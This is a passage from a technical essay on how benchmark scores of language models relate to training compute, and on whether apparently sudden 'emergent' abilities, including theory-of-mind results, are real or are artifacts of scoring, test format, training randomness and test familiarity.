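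That kind of error occurs when a developer's good recipe produces unusually high scores for a given amount of compute, because the method counts the recipe's benefit as extra compute. In the notation of the simple model of a score, part of the family effect a_f ends up in the estimate of log₁₀(C). A researcher who plots benchmark scores against these estimates will find a close fit because the estimates came from benchmark scores. The slope will mostly be that of the reference curve.

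Epoch AI therefore tells researchers to exclude such estimates from any analysis of benchmarks against compute. The figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are all of this type, so the warning covers several of the models people most want to include. It should also apply to social tests if scores on them correlate with scores on other benchmarks.

### What estimation error does to a slope

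Even if the compute estimates were made without using the test scores, random errors in them make the fitted line too flat. An error moves a model left or right on the chart without changing its score. The models with the highest estimates therefore include some whose compute was overestimated, and these score lower than models that really used that much compute. At the low end, some models' compute was underestimated, so their scores are too high for their position on the chart.

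The size of the effect depends on how the error compares with the real differences in compute:

fitted slope ≈ true slope × s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true values of log₁₀(C) among the models, and e is the standard deviation of the error. If s is 1 and e is 0.4, the factor is 1/1.16, so the estimated slope is 86% of the true slope. If the study includes only frontier models and s falls to 0.4, the factor is 0.16/0.32, or 50%. A true gain of 8 points per tenfold increase in compute would appear as 6.9 points in the first case and 4 in the second.

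An error of 0.4 is a reasonable guess for a closed model. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of a factor of 2.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.43. The table converts Epoch AI's three grades the same way.

| Quality of the compute estimates | e | Share of the slope left if s = 1 | Share left if s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 in 90% of cases | 0.29 | 92% | 66% |
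| Assumed error | 0.40 | 86% | 50% |
| Within a factor of 10 in 90% of cases | 0.61 | 73% | 30% |
| Within a factor of 31 in 90% of cases | 0.91 | 55% | 16% |

The narrow spread in the last column is realistic. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives compute figures for 25 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the logarithms of those figures have a standard deviation of about 0.39. Some of that variation is estimation error, so the true spread may be smaller.

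If a researcher knows the size of the error in the compute estimates, dividing the fitted slope by the shrinkage factor removes the bias. But this also increases the uncertainty. If the factor is 50%, both the slope and its standard error double. A flat line fitted to a dozen closed models is therefore very weak evidence that compute doesn't matter.

Adding family effects, which fixed the invented example of two families, can make this problem worse because it removes the large differences in compute between families and leaves only the smaller ones within them. If every family had two models a tenfold step apart and each estimate had an independent error of 0.4, the slope would shrink to about 76% of its true value. Errors shared within a family distort the slope less. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is calculated as ten times the GPT-4 estimate, and the GPT-4 estimate is three times too high, both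 points move by the same distance and the slope between them doesn't change. The slope's accuracy then depends entirely on whether the factor of ten is right.

### Predicting scores without knowing compute

Observational scaling laws don't require compute figures, at least for prediction. Ruan and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and it has three steps.

The method starts with a table of standard benchmark scores, with one row for each model. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of these scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first is close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly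 reflects programming. A model's values on these components form a short list of numbers, S, that summarises its abilities.

The next step connects S to compute, separately for each family:

S ≈ θ_f × log(C) + ν_f

The conversion rate θ_f is how much ability family f gains when its compute is multiplied by a given factor, and ν_f is the family's head start, like the family effect a_f in the simple model of a score.

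The last step connects S to the task of interest, such as performance as an agent:

accuracy ≈ σ(β · S + α)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1: 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and 4 becomes 98%. The same gain in ability therefore adds many points to a middling score but few to a score near the top. The weights β and the constant α are the same for every family.

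The method works for closed models because the last equation doesn't include compute. Ruan and colleagues took two collections of agent tasks, set aside the top 10% of models on each, and fitted the equation to the weaker ones. It accurately predicted the scores of the models they had set aside, which included GPT-4. Coding ability had a large weight for both collections. The method also predicted how much models would gain from writing out their reasoning before answering. In May 2024 the researchers published forecasts for models that did not exist yet, and these proved accurate for a set of 20 newer models that included Llama 3.1 405B. On the tasks where they compared the two, training FLOP was a much worse predictor than S, probably because the same amount of compute produces different levels of ability in different families.

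The equation's accurate predictions reveal little about what caused the scores. Two models could have the same S even if one needed ten times as much compute because its training data was worse. The equation would predict the same score for both on a new task. Both predictions may be right, but they don't show how much of the score came from compute. To find that out, a researcher would have to use the second step, which requires C, θ_f and ν_f. All three are unknown for a closed family.

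The charts can obscure this, because Ruan and colleagues' horizontal axis measures each model's ability by the FLOP a Llama 2 model would need to match it. A model trained on better data than Llama 2 gets a larger number than the compute it actually used. This is a sensible unit of ability, but it has the same problem as Epoch AI's score-based estimates if a reader takes it for real compute.

Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant component is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns instead models size as an influence on several abilities and allows for measurement error in every benchmark. This approach predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' did. If Kearns is right, calling the dominant component "general ability" may add little to saying that larger models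 score higher.

### The general factor and "Claudiness"

The Epoch Capabilities Index goes further and gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it, which resembles the models that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Every AI model has a capability, and every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 12%.

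Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The equation can place two models on one scale even if they have no test in common, as long as scores from other models link their tests. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. According to Epoch AI, the published version of the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

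The equation for the index doesn't include compute or release date, so a researcher can plot the index against compute without circular reasoning, provided the compute figures don't come from benchmarks. But the index is based only on scores, so it cannot show whether a rise came from compute, data or a developer's effort to do well on popular benchmarks.

Predictions based on a single number for each model had an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors followed a pattern by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

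Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for such patterns. One component accounted for about half of the variance, and all of its main weights were positive, so it is again a kind of general ability. A second component was only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce. Its weights were positive for computer-use and agent tasks and negative for video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

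The article considers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

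The size of the general component also depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. A model from 2019 and a model from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test.

### What would show a specifically social ability?

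A new theory-of-mind test could correlate strongly with the general component because larger models have become better at reasoning about beliefs, or because they have become better at following long instructions, keeping track of names, or answering multiple-choice questions. We can't distinguish these explanations from the correlation alone, so it isn't evidence of a specifically social improvement.

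A second social test helps. Say that two theory-of-mind tests each have a correlation of 0.8 with general ability. If general ability is all they share, their correlation with each other should be about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it is really 0.64, the tests have revealed nothing beyond general ability. If it is 0.85, they have something else in common, and its strength is the partial correlation:

(0.85 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.58

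That something could be social ability, but it could also be a shared format, such as short stories with two possible answers. To tell which, the researcher would need social tests in different formats and a non-social test in the same format as one of them. For example, a story about a camera that holds an outdated photograph requires the model to keep track of similar details, but not of anyone's beliefs.

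A partial correlation of zero wouldn't prove that models lack social ability. A model may need real skill at tracking beliefs to pass the test, and that skill may have improved alongside everything else. This would happen if developers trained for social skill and mathematics at the same time. In that case, comparing scores across models couldn't separate social skill from the other abilities, and doing so would require an experiment that changes one and not the other.

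Current indices help little here. Epoch AI describes versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for social reasoning.

### Giving every model the same practice

Researchers can partly remove one confounder, familiarity with a type of test, by experiment. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this familiarity from cheating, because a developer can add question-and-answer text to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores, without showing the model a test question. Models trained more in this way will score higher at the same compute.

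The researchers took 56 base models with known training compute, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. They then fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + error

Accuracy stays at chance until compute, C, reaches a threshold c, and then rises in proportion to log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so its coefficient, θ, is how much more accurate newer models are at equal compute. The researchers treated each family as a group when they tested whether θ could be due to luck.

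Newer models scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The lead disappeared after the researchers trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

| Test | Gap between newer and older models at equal compute (points) | Gap after the same practice (points) |
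|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Results on ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) suggest that the newer models had not simply memorised answers. These tests are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, and on that measure the newer models had no significant lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the options and asked for a letter, the newer models had a large lead. They were better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than at science or common sense. Trott and colleagues' false-belief test uses the probability method, so skill at multiple choice should affect its results less.

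Practice also reduced the differences between families. Without it, Qwen 1.5 was well ahead of Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at chance, so larger Pythia models seemed no better than smaller ones. After practice, all three families followed similar trends. Much of the apparent difference between families therefore came from how familiar the models were with the test.

Equal practice did not erase the effect of compute. After practice, models with more compute still scored higher, and compute predicted scores more closely, with R² rising from 0.943 to 0.989 on MMLU and from 0.901 to 0.958 on GSM8K. The researchers also checked the method on the older models. They gave one of two groups extra practice, which created gaps of 8.6 and 22.3 points, and then removed the gaps by training both groups further. This check is weaker evidence, because it shows that equal practice cancels an advantage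 that came from practice, but not that it preserves other advantages. For these two tests, the correction strengthens the case that compute matters and weakens the case that newer recipes had made better use of it.

Later work supports the method, with some reservations. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried it on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agree in ranking the models, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after practice. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time on average before practice and 88% after. The first principal component explained 86% of the variance after practice, up from 70%, and 93% among Qwen models alone. Some of the models'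 apparent specialisation was therefore probably due to differences in preparation. It is unknown whether this is true of Claudiness, since none of the 61 models was a Claude.

One of the 24 benchmarks, Social-IQA, tests social common sense. It asks about everyday situations, such as why someone acted as they did or how others will feel. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models by how well they predicted new text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and scientific preprints. The agreement between that ranking and the Social-IQA ranking, averaged over the three sources, rose from 0.54 to 0.70 with practice. So among models of up to 14 billion parameters, a good part of the difference in social common sense follows skill at predicting text, much of it about science and programming. We would expect this if Social-IQA mostly measures general ability, though a single benchmark is weak evidence.

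An independent group found a weakness in the method. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave one small mathematics model 1,000 practice examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on the same test varied by over 16% depending on the source, so giving every model the same practice is not entirely neutral. Their alternative needs almost no practice material. The model first trains on a single solved example to learn the format. It then answers the test questions many times, without seeing the solutions, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. The choice of example changed the result by less than 1%. Models did about equally well on questions that the researchers had kept out of this training, so training on the test questions themselves does not seem to have given them an unfair advantage.

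Wang and Heckel used this method to compare a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other groups had trained further to reason. In published results, those versions led by 27 points on average. After equal practice, the lead nearly vanished, and only a model distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 consistently stayed ahead. This exception supports the method by showing that equal practice can leave a real advantage in place, but it also means that distillation remains a confounder after the correction.

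Giving every model the same practice before testing will be harder for social and strategic tasks. A model that trains on thousands of false-belief stories may learn that the answer is usually the first location, and its score would then no longer measure whether it can reason about beliefs. Practice would also defeat the purpose of a test for evaluation awareness, where the interesting question is whether a model recognises a test without preparation. The correction also requires retraining the model, which some commercial developers don't easily allow, so it is hardest to apply to the models outsiders know least about.

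### The case for cross-family data

Comparisons between models from different developers can go wrong in many ways, but only these models cover the range of compute beyond controlled suites such as Pythia. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok-3 used roughly 20,000 times the compute of Pythia's largest model. With more compute, a trend that holds across the Pythia sizes may level off, or a task on which every Pythia model guesses may become easy.

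A sweep within one family also can't show whether its trend depends on that family's training data and methods. If false-belief scores rise with size in Qwen 2.5, the cause might be a feature of Alibaba's data that benefits larger models more. A similar slope in Llama, OLMo and Gemma would make that much less likely, because their developers used different text and methods. Different slopes would suggest that compute helps only in combination with something else. The best design is probably to test several sizes from each of many families, estimate a separate effect for each family, and check whether the slopes are similar. A researcher can then leave out one family at a time and test whether its slope can be predicted from the others.

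Closed models can help answer the question even without compute figures, because developers often sell a large and a small version of the same generation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o was trained with between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4o mini with between 1 × 10²⁴ and 1 × 10²⁵. These ranges are wide, but they show which model used more compute. If the larger version did better on a social test at each of five developers, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since five coin tosses all come up heads only about 3% of the time. This result would establish the direction of the effect but not its size. It would also leave open whether the larger versions had better post-training, though distillation would help the smaller ones.

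## Are sudden jumps in ability real, or made by the scoring?

The slopes in the earlier sections are based on the assumption that every tenfold increase in compute brings a similar gain. In some published charts, however, scores stay at the level of guessing over several model sizes and then rise steeply at the next one. If these jumps are real, small models are a poor guide to what a large one can do. If they come from how researchers score answers, a better scoring method would have shown the smaller models improving before the jump.

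### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that could not have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. The paper collects dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters), when scores rose well above chance. On the MMLU exam, models from three families did no better than guessing at around 10²² FLOP, but much better than guessing at 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

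The size at which an ability appeared varied between families. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to do arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with 13 billion. DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gopher both passed the MMLU threshold with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, but Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that the threshold for an ability isn't fixed and that better training data could lower it.

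Some of the jumps also occur between models of very different sizes. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla never beat guessing, but Google's PaLM did at 540 billion parameters. The next smaller PaLM had 62 billion parameters and about a tenth of the compute. No PaLM between those sizes was tested, so we can't tell whether the ability rose suddenly or steadily between them.

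Wei and colleagues noted that scoring by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, could make small improvements look like a sudden jump. On six of their tasks, the models' predictions of the right answer improved with size while the usual scores stayed flat. But they thought scoring was only part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and there is no partial credit.

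### The reply of 2023

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers' choice of score produces many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if all 20 are right. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

exact match = p²⁰

When accuracy per token (p) rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the share of answers the model gets right rises from 12% to 82%. A 9-point gain in accuracy per token therefore raises the reported score by 70 points.

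Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo connect this with size through the loss per token, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token. In many experiments this loss falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss is ℓ, each token is right with probability e^(−ℓ), and an answer of L tokens is right with probability e^(−Lℓ). The table shows an invented family of models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

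| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Average number of wrong tokens in 20 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 67% | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 82% | 3.6 | 1.8% |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 1,000 billion | 0.05 | 95% | 1.0 | 37% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by almost half with each step up in model size, while exact match stays near zero for the two smallest models and then climbs. A short test makes the climb look more sudden because, with 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the second smallest would score zero about one time in six. Exact match still follows a smooth but steep curve here, which looks like a jump mainly because there are few sizes and the low scores are too small to measure.

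Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether scoring creates the jumps, using GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped with model size when answers were four or five digits long. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's exact-match score was above chance.

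Multiple-choice accuracy also has a threshold, which answers Wei and colleagues' point about classification. A model gets no credit for a question until it gives the right option the highest probability, and then it gets full credit. The accuracy of Google's LaMDA models jumped on several multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks. The jumps disappeared when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo instead used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others). However, the threshold makes average accuracy jump only if many questions cross it at about the same model size. If they cross at different sizes, the average rises gradually.

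Over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because its strength depends on how many of the tasks use those two scores. A better argument is that researchers could look for jumps in some 88,000 combinations of about 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 model families, and a few will look sudden by luck. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claimed only that scoring had produced some of the reported jumps, not that real jumps are impossible. They also acknowledged that their simple formula treats errors in neighbouring tokens as independent when they aren't, though it gave curves much like the published ones.

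### Theory of mind with an eight-part pass mark

The best-known claim of a jump in theory of mind comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), which used an even stricter scoring rule. The study gave 40 false-belief tasks to 11 models. In half of the tasks, someone moves an object while the main character is away. In the other half, a container has a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag, reads the label without looking inside. The model then continues a sentence about what Sam tells a friend is in the bag.

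Each task had eight versions. Four were the false-belief story and three controls in which Sam's belief is true because she looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is in it. The other four were the same stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each version had one prompt about the facts and one about the belief, and a model solved the task only if it got all 16 answers right.

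GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved none of the tasks. Davinci-002, a larger model from January 2022, solved 5%. Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the version published in the journal PNAS, gives the same results for the last three models.

If a model gets each version right with probability q, and errors are independent, it solves a task with probability q⁸. Working backwards from the scores gives:

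| Model | Tasks solved | Implied accuracy per version |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 5% | 69% |
| davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 96.5% |

So an improvement of only about 15 points in accuracy on each version is enough to produce the 55-point jump between the last two rows. The zeros are even less informative, because a model with 72% accuracy on each version would still have about a 5% chance of solving none of the 40 tasks.

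Independence is doubtful, however, and it matters a great deal here. A model that ignores Sam and always names what is really in the bag would answer all the factual prompts correctly and get the belief right in the six true-belief versions, so it would pass 75% of the versions. The formula predicts that it would solve 10% of the tasks, but it would solve none. The strict score of zero describes this model better than its average does, because it cannot track beliefs. Kosinski included the controls for this reason, though Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommended testing further alternative explanations, such as associative learning.

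Now suppose a model tracks beliefs in some tasks and falls back on this shortcut in all the others. If it tracks them in 20% of tasks, it passes 80% of the versions. If it tracks them in 75% of tasks, it passes 94%. These averages are close to the 82% and 96.5% in the table, but here the higher score means the model really does track beliefs in a much larger share of tasks. We can't tell from the totals which account is right without knowing which versions each model failed.

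Without the controls, when each task had only two versions, davinci-003 solved 60% of the tasks. If its errors were independent and equally common on the controls, it would have solved 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the tasks with all eight versions. It actually solved 20%, so either its errors clustered in certain tasks or it found the controls easier than the false-belief stories.

The models also differed in more than size. Kosinski lists davinci-002, davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 175 billion parameters each, based on an outside estimate, so the rise from 5% to 20% came with no increase in listed size. GPT-4's size is unknown, and its data and post-training were different, so the last and largest rise can't be attributed to compute alone.

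Changing the test changed the results for the same models. An earlier version of the study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), used easier items and no true-belief controls, and davinci-002 solved 70% of the tasks. In the final version it solved 5%. This moved the apparent emergence of the ability from models of 2020 to 2022 to GPT-4 in 2023.

### Log-odds and the wrong answers

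For a choice between two answers, the log-odds is a score that can show gradual progress. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. In the story about David's wine, this is

log-odds = ln(p(garage) / p(fridge))

The log-odds are positive if the model favours the right answer, "garage", and negative if it favours "fridge". Suppose three models of increasing size assign probabilities of 2%, 5% and 12% to "garage", and 6%, 5% and 4% to "fridge". Their log-odds rise steadily from −1.1 to 0 to 1.1, but accuracy shows only a wrong answer, a tie and a right answer.

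Comparing two versions of a story is even more informative. Suppose a model's log-odds are −0.4 when David is away during the move and −1.6 when he watches it. The model chooses "fridge" both times, so it fails the false-belief story and passes the control, just as it would if it ignored David. But the difference of 1.2 shows that his absence shifted the prediction in the right direction. Taking the difference also removes any general preference for the word "fridge", which affects both versions equally.

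Many commercial models don't output their probabilities, but researchers can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. Kosinski drew 1,000 completions per prompt from GPT-4 for a few example tasks. When Sam looked into the bag before reading the label, GPT-4 wrote "popcorn" 88.5% of the time and "chocolate" 11.5%, which gives log-odds of about 2. In several other versions the wrong word never appeared, so the log-odds were above 5.8, but 1,000 samples are too few to show how far above.

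A continuous score can still be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked individual multiple-choice questions across five model families. They first measured the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. On ARC Challenge, a school science test, the correlation between this score and training compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, the correlation was that high for about 40% of the questions. Switching from this measure to the Brier score made little difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

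Accuracy is hard to forecast because the probabilities of the wrong answers also change as models grow. If the correct answer's probability rises from 2% to 4% while a wrong option's rises from 1% to 5%, the model has become better at predicting the correct answer but now chooses the wrong one. A forecast of accuracy therefore needs a forecast for each wrong option as well. Log-odds have the same problem because they also depend on the wrong answer's probability.

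Using only the correct answer's probability would not solve this. A larger model may raise the probability of both "garage" and "fridge" simply because it has learned that the sentence should end with a place from the story. The correct answer's probability, though easier to predict, would then improve without the model better understanding what David believes.

Continuous scores can still help with forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 training datasets, in which likelihood-based scores from models with 0.01% of the target compute made results on five benchmarks over 80% predictable. None of these benchmarks tests social reasoning.

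### A tipping point that survives a change of score

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that jumps under exact-match scoring will become gradual under a continuous score. According to the paper, a break in the continuous score itself would count against this explanation.

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them at many points during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school mathematics in each language), all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then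 began to improve.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on the two exams with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and the tipping point remained. The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but only to the level of an even guess. A model that always gives each of four options 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, where lower is better. The early models did worse than that because they gave high probabilities to wrong answers.

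The result supports the original claim that gains are sudden and unpredictable, but more strongly on unpredictability. Performance rose gradually after the tipping point, so the curve has a bend but no sudden leap. Nothing in the earlier scores on these tests indicated where the bend would come, which is the kind of unpredictability that mattered to Wei and colleagues.

Familiarity with the test format may explain part of the sudden jumps. As described in the previous section, Pythia models that scored at chance on MMLU showed a clear trend once they had practised on multiple-choice questions. But Du and colleagues found no tipping point on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format. They suspect that the difference comes from how hard the questions are.

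The three models followed nearly the same curve when plotted against loss. A small model trained on enough text can therefore pass the tipping point before a large one trained on little, so the ability does not appear at a fixed model size. The tipping point of 2.2 applies only to this set of models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. Another family's loss therefore does not show which abilities its models should have.

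Two recent reviews take a similar middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that the shape of a benchmark curve can't show whether a jump is real. They want evidence that a compact internal mechanism explains the ability and that intervening on the mechanism changes the model's behaviour. Most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have never been tested this way.

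### Luck in the training run

Randomness in training can make a gradual change look like a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (earlier titled *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*), trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, with different random seeds. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that mostly had not.

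As model size increased, the share of successful runs and the average score both rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model per size usually gets a result near the most common one, and so sees a jump.

Suppose a training run has a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of success at three model sizes, and a developer trains one model at each size. The chart has a 64% chance of showing a single jump from failure to success, equally likely at either step. It has a 20% chance of showing a larger model failing where a smaller one succeeded. The success rate averaged over many runs at each size would rise in a straight line.

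Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which is continuous, and the results still had two peaks, so exact-match scoring did not create the two groups. The chance of success itself changed suddenly at one point. No model with fewer than three layers learned to handle the longer numbers, whatever the seed, but some runs with three layers did. Most runs succeeded only in still larger models, so the visible jump came at a size well above the smallest one that could learn the skill.

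Training large models hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and retrained the whole model on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text came from MMLU, the smaller models split into two groups. One scored near zero because its answers weren't valid choices, and the other scored 25% or more. The larger models consistently scored around or above 25%. The split in the smaller models also appeared in the loss.

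These models shared nearly all of their original pretraining, so the experiment can't show how much independently trained large models would vary. The split also largely reflected whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust a jump between two models when the developer trained each only once.

### Harder formats penalise small models more

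Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed from developmental psychology the idea that a child may have an ability but still fail a test of it because the question is confusing or the answer is hard to say. Hu and Frank asked whether such extra demands affect weaker language models more than stronger ones.

The researchers tested 13 base models from five families on four kinds of task, each in an easier and a harder format. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the harder format, the model had to write the price of the coat. In the easier one, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the right answer ($1.50) and to a tempting wrong answer ($3). For grammar, the harder format required the model to say which of two sentences was more correct, and the easier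 one checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability.

The gap between formats was generally larger in smaller models. The statistical test confirmed this for three of the four tasks, but not for problems like the one about the coat. Pythia was an exception, with roughly the same gap at every size. Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B on two of the tasks, and the abilities showed up earlier in training with the easier format.

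A test's format can greatly change the trend across model sizes. Suppose that the log-odds of a correct answer are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 at three sizes, and that a harder format subtracts 2, 1 and 0. Accuracy is 62%, 73% and 82% in the easy format, and 18%, 50% and 82% in the hard one. The largest model scores the same in both, but the hard format makes what was modest growth in the easy format seem like an ability appearing from almost nothing.

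Some of the gap in small models may reflect luck in the easier format rather than hidden ability, because random guessing gets half of two-way choices right but almost never produces a correct written answer. The grammar test avoids this problem because both formats offer two choices, but the effect there was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Hu and Frank scored word prediction by log-probability, which involves no guessing, and found clearer support for the effect (p = 0.005).

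Kosinski's tasks have demands of this kind too. The model had to continue the story with the expected word. In one story, about a container of bullets or pills, a model might write "valuable evidence" instead, which counted as wrong although it isn't clearly false. Kosinski also points out that a model could fail a story about a transparent container because it doesn't understand transparency, even if it understands belief.

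### Thresholds that matter in use

One could reply that exact match is often the right score. If a 20-step plan fails when any step fails, a user cares whether the whole plan works. Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises the plan's chance of success from 12% to 82%, which is enough to make the model useful in practice.

This is a good argument about usefulness, but it doesn't show that the model changed suddenly or unpredictably. Anyone who measured 95% accuracy on the individual steps could have predicted a success rate of about 36%. So it makes sense to report both the overall success rate, which measures what the model can do today, and the step accuracy, which indicates how close it is to doing more.

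The threshold also becomes less sharp if the model can correct itself. If it notices half of its mistakes and gets one more try at each of those steps, the plan succeeds 32% of the time when each step is 90% reliable, and 90% of the time when each step is 99% reliable. Conversations often allow this kind of correction, since a person who is misunderstood can say so. An eight-out-of-eight rule is a sensible way to rule out shortcuts in a theory-of-mind test, but it is therefore a poor way to estimate how often a model will misread someone in practice.

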